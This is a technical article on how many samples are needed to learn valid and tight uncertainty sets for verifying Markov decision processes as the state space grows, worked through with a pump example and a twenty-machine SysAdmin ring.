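# How much data a learned uncertainty set needs as the state space grows

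## Fix the model, the guarantee and the sampling access

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that changes step by step, partly through someone's choices and partly through chance. Engineers use MDPs to model network protocols, robots and maintenance schedules. A probabilistic model checker is a program that can compute from an MDP how likely a given controller is to end in failure, but it needs every transition probability as input. The designer of a formal protocol can specify these probabilities. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that for most physical systems, they have to be estimated by watching the system run.

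A model estimated from data is slightly wrong, so a safety proof for it may not hold for the real system. One solution is to keep every model that fits the data reasonably well, so that the set very probably contains the true one, and then check the controller against the worst model in the set. This only helps if the set is small. The number of observations needed to make it small, and how that number grows with the size of the system, depend on what the analyst wants to guarantee and may sample.

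### The model and the property

An MDP has S states, A actions and a probability distribution over next states that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks the action. Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability. The most important events for safety are reachability events, in which the system enters a set of bad states, either at any time or within a horizon of H steps. A property is a requirement on such an event, for instance that its probability stay below 1%.

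When the transition probabilities are known, a backward recursion gives the answer. Write u_k(s) for the probability of entering the bad set within k steps from state s. It equals 1 in every bad state, u_0 equals 0 everywhere else, and for the other states

$$u_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, u_k(s').$$

An interval MDP replaces each probability P(s′ | s, a) with a lower and an upper bound. A credal set is more general. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions (convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member). *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower and upper expectation of a function as its smallest and largest average over the set. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) describes MDPs with "transition credal sets", one for each transition distribution. The whole model's uncertainty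 set then contains every combination of one distribution from each credal set.

### From counts to a set

Take a pump with three possible next states: healthy, worn and broken. An engineer tries one action in one state 100 times and records 70 healthy, 20 worn and 10 broken. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, puts an interval around each frequency with half-width

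$$c = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/(2n)},$$

where n is the number of trials and δ′ the probability that the interval misses. Suppose the engineer accepts a total failure probability δ of 0.05 and gives a third of it to each outcome. Then c is 0.155, and the intervals are 0.545 to 0.855 for healthy, 0.045 to 0.355 for worn and 0 to 0.255 for broken. All three hold together with probability at least 95%, because the chances of separate misses at most add up (the union bound).

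This recipe is standard in statistical model checking, the branch of verification that works from samples, but it needs more data than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends two narrower intervals. One of them, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact distribution of the count. For the broken pump, the same 100 trials give a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.041 to 0.194.

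The alternative is to bound the distribution as a whole. An L1 ball contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most some radius d. For m successors the usual choice, the Weissman bound, is

$$d = \sqrt{2\ln((2^m-2)/\delta)/n},$$

which gives 0.309 for the pump. That is exactly twice c, and with three successors the ball and the box of Hoeffding intervals turn out to be the same set. From four successors on they differ: the box then allows two probabilities to rise by c while two others fall by c, and the ball allows barely half that much movement in total.

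### The worst case, one step at a time

If the chance of ending in the bad set is 0 from healthy, 0.2 from worn and 1 from broken, the observed frequencies give an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a short procedure for finding the worst distribution within the intervals. It starts every successor at its lower bound. These bounds sum to 0.591, which leaves 0.409 to assign, starting with the most harmful successor. Broken gets 0.255, which brings it to its upper bound. The rest goes to worn, which rises to 0.2, and healthy stays at 0.545. The worst-case chance is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.255 × 1 = 0.295. For an L1 ball, the procedure moves probability equal to half the radius from the least harmful successors to the most harmful one.

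Robust value iteration does this in every state at every step:

$$\bar u_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p \in C(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \bar u_k(s'),$$

where C(s, a) is the credal set of the pair. The result bounds the failure probability from above in every model of the set. For a reward, where small is bad, a minimum replaces the maximum.

The step-by-step maximum depends on rectangularity, which means that the choice at one pair must not restrict the choice at another. Without it, evaluating a policy over the set is NP-hard in general. The recursion also allows a different worst distribution at each step, so over a finite horizon its bound is at least as high as the worst value of any single model in the set, and can be higher.

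### Validity and tightness

An uncertainty set is valid if it contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. It is tight if the bound computed from it is close enough to the true value to decide whether a requirement is met. Validity alone requires no data. The interval from 0 to 1 for every transition is always valid, but the failure bound it yields for the pump is 1. After 100 trials the bound is 0.295, and after 10,000 trials with the same frequencies it is 0.155. If the failure probability must be below 0.2, the bound from 100 trials is valid but too loose to certify the pump. The half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data.

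To keep the guarantee, the analyst has to divide δ among all the transitions in the model. The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the half-width of the interval by the number of transitions. In the pump example, that gives a half-width of 0.045. If the true probability of staying healthy is 0.7, an interval that narrow misses it about one time in three.

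Checking the data repeatedly undermines the guarantee in a subtler way. Suppose a procedure samples for a while, computes the intervals, and continues if they are too wide. Each interval may miss with probability δ at its own sample size, but the procedure stops at a time that depends on the data, and the guarantee does not cover that time. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this gap in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on the problem. They could not make the existing programs fail reliably in practice, because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative, but a certificate needs a valid proof. They close the gap with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one per sample size, that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. This adds a term of order log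 log n under the square root, which grows very slowly.

### Sets that shrink and sets of fixed size

Robust reinforcement learning uses the same recursion for a different purpose, so its results are easy to misread. The designer picks the set's radius by hand, typically to cover the gap between a simulator and the environment where the policy will run. More data help locate the set's centre, which is the nominal model that generates the samples, but do not shrink the radius. In this literature, "sample complexity" is the number of samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case value over the fixed set is within ε of the best achievable.

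Beyond a certain radius, a larger uncertainty set can need fewer samples, the opposite of what a verifier would expect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied balls of radius σ in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Up to logarithmic factors, a ball with σ below about 1 − γ needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, as many as planning without robustness. A larger ball needs only (1 − γ)/σ times that number. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, found a more extreme case using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, about SA/p_min samples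 are enough, regardless of ε. A set that large contains, for every possible successor, the distribution that goes there with certainty, so the learner only has to find out which successors are possible.

A verifier needs a radius that comes from the data. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) chooses the radius from the number of samples N so that the robust value bounds the real cost, and examines how large N must be for the resulting policy to be nearly optimal.

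### Access and prior knowledge

Analysts can get their observations in several ways, from the most generous to the least:

- A sampling oracle returns a fresh next state for any state-action pair the analyst names. The literature calls it a generative model. Simulators often allow this and running machines seldom do.
- With resets, the analyst starts each run in the initial state, chooses actions along the way and can begin again. States that runs rarely reach yield little data.
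- A single run offers no way back. If the system enters a region it cannot leave, everything outside stays as uncertain as it was.
- Logged data are a fixed record of past transitions, over which the analyst has no control.

Kueffner and colleagues note that even a log of unknown origin supports a valid bound, but the bound may be wide and stay wide. Reaching a chosen precision requires more batches of data from a logging policy that keeps trying every action.

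The analyst may know in advance the support of each distribution, meaning the set of next states with non-zero probability. If the analyst knows only p_min, or a lower bound on it, the support can be learned from data. Once the lower confidence bounds of the successors seen so far add up to 1 − p_min or more, no other successor is possible. Without either kind of prior knowledge, no finite sample can rule out a very rare transition, which makes guarantees over an unlimited horizon impossible. Papers name these cases differently. "Black box" usually means that only p_min is known. "Grey box" means a known support in Kueffner and colleagues' paper, but in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) it means that p_min and the number of successors of each state-action pair are known, but not which states they are.

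### Reading a sample bound

An upper bound on sample complexity gives a number of samples that is enough for a particular method on every model in some class. A minimax lower bound gives a number of samples that every method needs, at minimum, on some model in the class. If the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, the question of how many samples are needed is settled for that class. For ordinary discounted planning with a sampling oracle, they agree at SAH³/ε², where H = 1/(1 − γ), as *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts. For total variation balls, the best upper bound before Shi and colleagues' work grew with S² and the lower bound with S, which left a gap of a factor of a million for a system with a million states.

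A lower bound concerns the hardest model in the class, and a particular system may be far easier.

Papers also measure sample size in different units. Wang and colleagues draw N samples for each state-action pair, or N·S·A in total, so confusing the two figures gives an error of a factor of S·A. Others count transitions, or trajectories of H transitions each. The paper on Borel spaces counts draws of a random disturbance that drives the system.

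### Twenty machines in a ring

The running example is a version of SysAdmin, a planning benchmark from *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011). Twenty machines stand in a ring, each up or down. A machine's chance of being up at the next step depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states. At each step an administrator reboots at most one machine. A rebooted machine is always up at the next step, whereas in the original it is up only with high probability. A state lists the condition of all twenty machines, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and 21 actions. That makes 22,020,096 state-action pairs, which matches the formula (N + 1)·2^N that *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives for a ring of N machines.

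All machines are working at the start. The property is that fewer than ten machines are down at each of the 50 steps. The bad set is large, containing the 616,666 states with ten or more machines down.

*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses a nearly identical system, with the same number of machines, a reboot that always succeeds and 50 steps, except that each machine depends only on itself and its predecessor. A running machine stays up with probability 0.95 if its predecessor is up and 0.525 if not. A machine that is down recovers without a reboot with probability 0.0475 if its predecessor is up and 0.0238 if not. The chance that all twenty machines go from down to up in one step without a reboot is therefore about 3 × 10^−33. This is p_min for the system, but knowing it has no practical use.

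The count also depends on whether the data come as single samples or as runs. Observing every state-action pair once takes 22 million calls to a sampling oracle. With runs of 50 steps, the same coverage takes at least 440,402 runs, even if no step repeats a pair. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also uses runs in its learning tests on a ten-machine ring, but those last 10 steps.

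## Work out the data for the whole transition table

Seeing each of the ring's 22 million state-action pairs once is not enough, because one observation gives almost no information about a probability. The most thorough plan is to estimate every row of the transition table to within L1 distance ε of the true row. A row is the distribution over next states for one state-action pair, so the table has SA rows with S entries each. The resulting set can be used for any policy and any property, but it requires a very large number of observations, which grows with S².

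### The cost of one row

In n samples from one row, the observed frequencies are too high for some successors and too low for others by the same total amount. Each total is half the L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. The L1 distance therefore stays below ε as long as no set of successors has an observed frequency that exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more.

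For one fixed set of successors, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of such an overstatement at no more than exp(−nε²/2). A row with S successors has 2^S subsets. The empty set and the full set can never be wrong, so the union bound over the rest gives

$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^S-2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This is the Weissman inequality behind the radius used for the pump. If each of the SA rows gets an equal share of the failure probability δ, solving for n gives

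$$n = \frac{2\left[\ln(2^S-2)+\ln(SA/\delta)\right]}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per pair. The first logarithm is about 0.69S and the second is usually tiny beside it. That makes roughly S/ε² samples per pair and S²A/ε² for the table.

For a system with 1,000 states and 10 actions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 693.1 and 13.8. Each state-action pair therefore needs 141,393 samples, and the whole table needs 1.4 × 10^9. Lowering δ to one in a billion would increase these numbers by only about 2%, whereas halving ε would quadruple them.

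For the ring of twenty machines, treated as a flat table with the same ε and δ, the logarithms are 726,817 and 21.5. Each pair then needs 1.5 × 10^8 samples, and the whole table needs 3.2 × 10^15. A simulator that returned a million transitions per second would take a century to generate them. Even then, the guarantee would be modest, because an L1 error of 0.1 can shift the probability of a set of successors by 0.05 in a single step.

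A sharper inequality slightly reduces the data needed. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) bounds the average L1 error by √(S/n) and adds a term for deviations from the average. This lowers the requirement to about 136,000 samples per pair for the 1,000-state system and 1.1 × 10^8 for the ring. *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms* (2018) quotes the original Weissman theorem, which has a larger constant in the exponent when one outcome dominates. If one successor has probability 0.99, this constant cuts the data needed by more than half, but the analyst would have to know that probability beforehand.

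A tighter bound could not save much more data on a row that may be uniform. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) gives the L1 error for S equally likely successors when the number of samples, n, is large. The error averages √(2(S − 1)/(πn)) and is rarely far from that. With 1,000 successors, getting even the average error down to 0.1 takes about 64,000 samples, so the Weissman figure is too high by a factor of at most 2.2.

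They did this calculation to dispute a 2017 lemma by Agrawal and Jia, whose bound on the L1 error doesn't depend on S. By that lemma, 2,763 samples per pair would be enough for the 1,000-state system. But with that many samples, the average error on a uniform row would be about 0.48, nearly five times the analyst's target.

### Why separate intervals do not help

Many verification tools put an interval around each entry instead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so with Hoeffding's inequality. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately replaces an L1 ball with a box of intervals, because it needs an interval MDP to compute its shield (a filter that blocks unsafe actions). The table has S²A entries, so each interval may miss with probability δ/(S²A), and the Hoeffding half-width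 is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2S^2A/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here S appears only inside a logarithm, so the S² seems to have disappeared. With 141,393 samples per pair, the half-width for the 1,000-state system is just 0.0087.

But the errors that the intervals allow add up across the row. If the 1,000 successors are equally likely, each has probability 0.001 and an interval that reaches up to 0.0097. A distribution can then put nearly all its weight on 103 of them and stay within every interval, yet be at an L1 distance of 1.79 from the observed frequencies (the maximum is 2). To keep the whole box within ε, the half-width has to shrink to about ε/S. That takes on the order of S²/ε² samples per pair (ignoring logarithms) and S³A/ε² for the table, S times as many as the L1 ball needs.

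Bernstein's inequality does better because its intervals are narrower for rare successors. In the version due to Maurer and Pontil, the half-width for an observed frequency p̂ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat p(1-\hat p)L}{n}} + \frac{7L}{3n}, \qquad L=\ln(4S^2A/\delta).$$

The square roots of S frequencies that sum to 1 add up to at most √S, so the half-widths along a row add up to at most √(2LS/n) + 7LS/(3n). Apart from the logarithm, this is of order √(S/n), the same as the radius of the L1 ball, so the whole table again needs on the order of S²A/ε² samples.

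The table below compares the three sets for the 1,000-state system when all successors appear equally often in 141,393 samples. The middle columns give the highest probability of landing in a group of bad successors that each set allows.

| Set | 1 bad successor | 100 bad | 500 bad | Samples per pair to stay within L1 distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – |
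| Hoeffding box | 0.0097 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Bernstein box | 0.0019 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10^6 |
| L1 ball | 0.051 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.4 × 10^5 |

For a single bad successor, the ball is the worst choice because it allows probability equal to half its radius to move to that one state. For a large bad set, like the ring's, it is by far the best. An analyst who wants both advantages can build a ball and a Bernstein box, each with half of δ, and keep only the distributions that lie in both. This needs hardly any extra data, since δ appears only inside a logarithm.

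In a row with many successors, most of the looseness of an interval MDP comes from slack adding up across the entries. Dividing δ among the ten million entries of the 1,000-state table only doubles each half-width, but papers on interval MDPs tend to explain the looseness by this division. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that interval-MDP bounds became much more conservative in a larger test environment, and attributed this to the growing number of transitions that share the confidence budget. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* makes a similar point.

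### Why no method can avoid S²A

So far the estimator has been the observed frequencies. No other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The proof uses tables that encode many hidden random bits.

Suppose S is even and the successors in each row are split into S/2 pairs. For each pair, a fair coin flip decides which successor gets probability (1 + τ)/S and which gets (1 − τ)/S, where τ is at most 1/2. Each row still sums to 1 and looks nearly uniform, but it encodes S/2 random bits.

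We can recover most of these bits from an accurate estimate of the row. In each couple, we guess that the favourite is the successor with the higher estimated probability. If a guess is wrong, the favourite's true probability is 2τ/S higher than its partner's, but its estimated probability is no higher, so that couple contributes at least 2τ/S to the L1 error. A total error of ε therefore allows at most εS/(2τ) wrong guesses. With τ = 4ε, this is S/8, a quarter of the bits. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, the favourites have probability 0.0014 and their partners 0.0006.

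A sample gives information about a couple's favourite only if it lands in that couple, which on average two samples in every S do. Each of these samples is like a toss of a coin that comes up heads with probability either (1 + τ)/2 or (1 − τ)/2. Telling two such coins apart takes on the order of 1/τ² tosses, so finding most of the favourites takes on the order of S/τ² samples from the row.

To make this exact, compare two rows that differ in a single bit. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one sample helps to tell them apart, is (2τ/S) ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)), or at most 4.4τ²/S. Over n samples the divergence is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a bound on total variation distance, and it follows that any guess at the bit is wrong with probability at least

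$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\tau\sqrt{\frac{2.2\,n}{S}}\right).$$

A method that estimates the row to within ε with probability 0.99 gets at most 26% of the bits wrong on average. This expression is therefore at most 0.26, and substituting τ = 4ε shows that n must be at least about S/(150ε²).

If every row uses fresh coins, samples from one row carry no information about the bits of another, even if the method chooses where to sample next based on earlier samples. Each of the SA rows therefore needs its own S/(150ε²) samples, so the whole table needs at least S²A/(150ε²).

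The proof's constant is loose: for the 1,000-state system, it shows only that about 650 samples per pair are necessary, while 141,393 are known to be enough. But the ratio between the two figures stays near 200 however large S becomes, so the data needed does grow with S². The larger figure is the one to use for budgeting.

The ring needs much less data than these nearly uniform tables. A second bound in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* replaces √S with the sum of the square roots of the row's probabilities. With the failure rates from the Power-UCT version of the ring, that sum is about 37 when all twenty machines are up and the administrator reboots none, whereas √S is 1,024. About 140,000 samples, a thousandth of the flat budget, then bring the average L1 error down to 0.1. If working and broken machines alternate around the ring, it takes about 3.5 million samples. The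 analyst cannot plan on these smaller sample sizes without already knowing a good deal about the probabilities.

### From hidden bits to rewards

A verifier needs the values of policies more than it needs the transition table, and an error in a row that no policy reaches does no harm. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that the amount of data needed for this weaker goal still grows as S²A if the same data must serve for every possible reward.

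In this setting, a learner first collects trajectories of H steps without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and must use only the data it already has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. So ε now measures error in a total that can be as large as H, and the sample size is the number of whole trajectories.

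Their method succeeds with on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² trajectories, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. It neglects a state at a given step if every policy reaches it there with probability below ε/(2SH²), so some rows of the table may be inaccurate. This is unavoidable for states that no policy can reach. They prove that the estimated model still gives the value of every policy to within ε, for all rewards at once.

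To prove their lower bound, Jin and colleagues had to recover the hidden bits from the learner's choice of actions, because the learner reports a policy rather than a row. The table proof doesn't require this step.

They start with a single state. Each of its A actions leads to one of many terminal states. The probabilities are nearly uniform, but a hidden string of +1s and −1s for each action raises some slightly and lowers others. Each action's string comes from a list whose length is exponential in the number of terminal states, and any two strings on the lists are almost uncorrelated. To test whether a candidate string is the true one for some action, they choose rewards that favour the terminal states the candidate raises and, at half the strength, penalise those that a rival string raises. If the candidate is true, the action is the best choice for every rival. If it is false, one of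 the rivals is the action's true string, and the rewards that use that rival make the action the worst choice. The learner's answers for all these rewards therefore identify the string.

Fano's inequality limits how well the right item can be picked from a long list with little information, and it then gives the number of samples. The information needed is the logarithm of the list's length, which is proportional to S, and one try of the action supplies at most ε². The state therefore requires order S/ε² tries of each action, or SA/ε² across all actions.

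The construction next places many copies of this state at the bottom of a binary tree whose transitions the learner knows. The copies share the same terminal states, so the number of copies and the number of terminal states can both be proportional to S. If passing through one chosen copy earns a reward of 1, any near-optimal policy must go to that copy and then act well. The learner does not know in advance which copy will be chosen, so it must learn them all. Each trajectory passes through only one copy, so the trajectories needed for the separate copies add up to S²A/ε².

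The bound depends on the horizon H because the system never leaves the terminal states, which can give a reward at every remaining step. A mistake at the chosen copy can then lose up to H times as much reward, so the learner has to solve each copy to an accuracy of order ε/H. The final bound is of order S²AH²/ε² trajectories.

### Transitions that change with time

In the ring, a machine's failure rate is the same at step 40 as at step 1. If the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the table has H versions of each row, and the data needed grows by another factor of H. For this case, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that needs order S²AH³/ε² trajectories and, according to Ridel and Cohen, conjectured that no method could do better.

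Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved the conjecture with a small change to the tree. They let the learner choose how long to wait at the root. Its departure time determines when it reaches the copies at the bottom, and their hidden strings are different at each time. A trajectory goes down the tree only once, so it gives information about one copy at one time. The learner earns reward for waiting until a chosen step and then for reaching a chosen copy at the corresponding time. Varying the departure time over the first quarter of the horizon gives H/4 independent versions of the earlier problem. Each version takes order S²AH²/ε² trajectories, so the total is of order S²AH³/ε², which matches the known upper bounds up to logarithms.

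For transitions that stay the same, they cite an upper bound of S²AH²/ε² by Zhang and colleagues, which matches Jin and colleagues' lower bound. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers settled the limits for finite tables only very recently, and only in several major models.

These upper bounds have an extra factor of S because the proof controls the estimation error for every possible value function at once. The factor of S in the Weissman inequality arises the same way, from controlling the error for every set of successors. If the analyst fixes a modest number of rewards before collecting the data, the S² in the bounds falls to S.

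### When each pair has few successors

In many systems only a few next states are possible from any one state. If every pair has at most b possible successors, the error of a row involves b entries instead of S, and the cost becomes

$$n = \frac{2\left[\ln(2^b-2)+\ln(SA/\delta)\right]}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per pair. The table then needs order SAb/ε² samples, plus a logarithmic term. The lower-bound proof carries over too, with b/2 hidden bits in each row. With b = 10, the 1,000-state system needs 4,149 samples per pair and 4.1 × 10^7 in all, about 34 times fewer than before. The saving falls short of 100 because ln(SA/δ), which was negligible when rows had 1,000 successors, now accounts for two thirds of the cost.

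The analyst can use this formula without knowing which states the b successors are. Observed frequencies never give weight to an impossible successor, so the L1 error depends only on how many possible ones there are. Knowing which states are possible still makes the set more useful, because otherwise the ball contains distributions that move weight ε/2 to a disastrous state that cannot come next.

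*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) assumes that each state's possible successors are known, and builds intervals only for transitions to them. The assumption is fair when the design or physics determines which successors are possible. For example, a robot on a grid can only move to a neighbouring cell, and a counter that goes up by one cannot jump by seven.

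A list of successors compiled from the data should not be treated as known, because it may be incomplete. A successor with probability 0.001 has about a 1.6% chance of not appearing in 4,149 samples. If each of the 10,000 pairs had one such successor, the list would miss about 160 of them. A list drawn up from normal operation also tends to leave out faults, which are the transitions a safety case is about. If the true system can make a transition that is missing from the list, the uncertainty set does not contain the true system, and the stated confidence of 1 − δ does not hold.

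A list of possible successors is of little use for the ring, because any machine may be up or down at the next step except one that the administrator has just rebooted. A reboot leaves 2^19 = 524,288 possible successors, and doing nothing leaves all 1,048,576. Using the list cuts the flat budget from 3.2 × 10^15 to 1.7 × 10^15 samples.

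## Ask whether one property is enough

A safety case for the ring of twenty machines requires only the probability that, under the administrator's policy, ten or more machines will be down at once within 50 steps. We can estimate this probability to within 0.01, with 99% confidence, by simulating the policy for a total of 1.3 million transitions. Learning an accurate transition table would take 3.2 × 10^15 samples, although we could then use the table to answer every other question about the ring as well.

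The cost depends on how many questions the same data must answer:

| Target | Growth with states and actions |
|---|---|
| One policy, one bounded-time property | none |
| One policy, m properties fixed in advance | none, but grows with log m |
| A near-optimal policy for one known reward | SA |
| Near-optimal policies for m rewards fixed in advance | SA log m |
| Every reward, or every policy, from the same data | S²A |

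### Simulate one policy

Under a fixed policy, each run of the ring either enters the bad set within 50 steps or does not. Independent runs are therefore like tosses of one coin whose bias is the failure probability. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough to estimate this probability to within ε. With ε = δ = 0.01 that makes 26,492 runs, or 1.3 million transitions. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a ring of forty machines would need no more runs. Most of the table stays unseen.

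Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445. In their survey of existing tools, only two of ten used a method with a valid proof when the user asked for a given precision. Most of the others sampled until an interval looked narrow enough, the same stopping error that Kueffner and colleagues found in work on MDPs.

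Very rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the failure probability must be below 10^-6. Estimating it to within 10^-6 by Hoeffding's inequality would take 2.6 trillion runs. But if the failure probability were p or more, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs would be at most (1 − p)^n. Setting this bound equal to δ gives n of about ln(1/δ)/p, so 4.6 million runs without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10^-6.

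To pass this test reliably, the system has to be much safer than the requirement. If its true failure probability is half the limit, all 4.6 million runs will succeed only about 10% of the time. If it is a tenth of the limit, they will all succeed 63% of the time. An analyst who sees a failure also cannot keep testing until a long enough streak of successes turns up. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 6.6 million runs, and the analyst has to choose it before testing starts.

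Textbook intervals based on the normal distribution are especially unreliable for rare events. Budde and colleagues tried one on a small model in which all the expected reward comes from a path that one run in a thousand takes. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time. It missed the other 61% of the time, which is the chance that none of the 500 runs takes the path.

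### Find a policy without an accurate table

Simulation evaluates an existing policy. To find a good policy, a learner has to compare actions, and in the worst case it has to try nearly all of them.

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove this with an MDP in which the learner waits for any number of steps, moves down a known tree to a leaf and takes an action there. Every action at every leaf leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except that one action, at one leaf and one step, is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. There are order SAH combinations of leaf, action and step. The good state gives a reward at each remaining step, so an advantage of ε/H in probability adds about ε to the total reward, and detecting it takes order H²/ε² runs per combination. The total is of order SAH³/ε² runs, or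 SAH²/ε² if the transitions are the same at every step.

Each leaf action in this construction has only two outcomes, and the learner has to find a single fact. In the tables used for the S²A bound, by contrast, every row contained S/2 hidden random bits.

On the order of SA samples are also enough, even though the table has S²A entries. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, contrast the size of this table with the one number per state-action pair that Q-learning stores.

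An inaccurate table can still give good plans because a planner uses each row only to compute an average. Let V(s′) be the chance of failure after moving to state s′. The planner needs the average of V over the next states, and its error is

$$\sum_{s'} \left(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right) V(s').$$

If V does not depend on the data, this is the error in an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error is below η at all SA state-action pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, once each pair has ln(2SA/δ)/(2η²) samples. This holds even if individual entries are far off, because their errors largely cancel in the average.

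Keeping the L1 error within 0.1 takes more data because it limits the planner's error to 0.05 for every V at once. In the 1,000-state system, that takes 141,393 samples per pair, while limiting the planner's error to 0.05 for a single V takes 2,902. In the ring, every V takes 1.5 × 10^8 samples per pair and a single V takes 4,442.

For a fixed policy, the true V is unknown but does not depend on the data, so the argument applies directly. Errors from successive steps still add up, so the final bounds depend on the horizon. Choosing the best policy is harder because the planner computes its estimate of V from the same samples as the row, and this estimate may be too high exactly where the row has errors.

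A 2020 technique by Agarwal and colleagues removes most of this dependence. To examine a row of state s, they turn s into a dead end with a fixed value u, so the values of the other states no longer depend on samples taken in s. For one particular u, all values are the same as in the original estimated model, so they depend on the row only through u. Their proof covers the possible values of u with a fine grid, which makes the logarithm in the bound larger.

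### Rates settled up to constants

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, remove the grid. They consider the gap between u and the value that s would have if the planner computed it from the row. This gap increases with u, so bounding it at two endpoints bounds it everywhere between them. As a result, sampling every pair equally often and solving the estimated model as if it were exact finds an ε-optimal policy with

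$$\frac{SA\log(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to a constant factor. The bound holds for every meaningful ε, up to the largest possible value of 1/(1 − γ). The same samples also estimate the best achievable value to within ε.

They also settle the rates for average reward, where a policy's score is its long-run reward per step. In this setting, B replaces the factor 1/(1 − γ)³. B is a bound on how much more total reward an optimal policy collects from the best starting state than from the worst. The method uses B to choose a discount factor. An analyst who does not know B can instead solve the estimated model without discounting, but the factor is then the diameter D, which is at least as large as B. D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states.

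Their lower bounds match these rates for a sampling oracle when the method fixes the number of samples for each pair in advance. For methods that choose each sample based on earlier data, the known lower bounds have log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ).

In the discounted case, the upper and lower bounds match only up to constants, and those constants differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million. The constant is 1,369 in the proven upper bound and about 1/70,000 in the lower bound. The result establishes how the data needed grows with S, A, γ and ε, but it can't be used to decide how much data to collect.

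### How S² comes back

An analyst can check many properties on the same runs. If the analyst fixes m properties in advance and allows each a failure probability of δ/m, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2m/δ). For the ring, one property takes 26,492 runs, a thousand take 61,031, and a million take 95,570.

Some infinite families of properties need no extra runs. Suppose each run records the largest number of machines that were down at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for expected rewards, bounds the error for every threshold on this number simultaneously, with the same 26,492 runs. The analyst could therefore change the limit from ten machines to eight after looking at the data.

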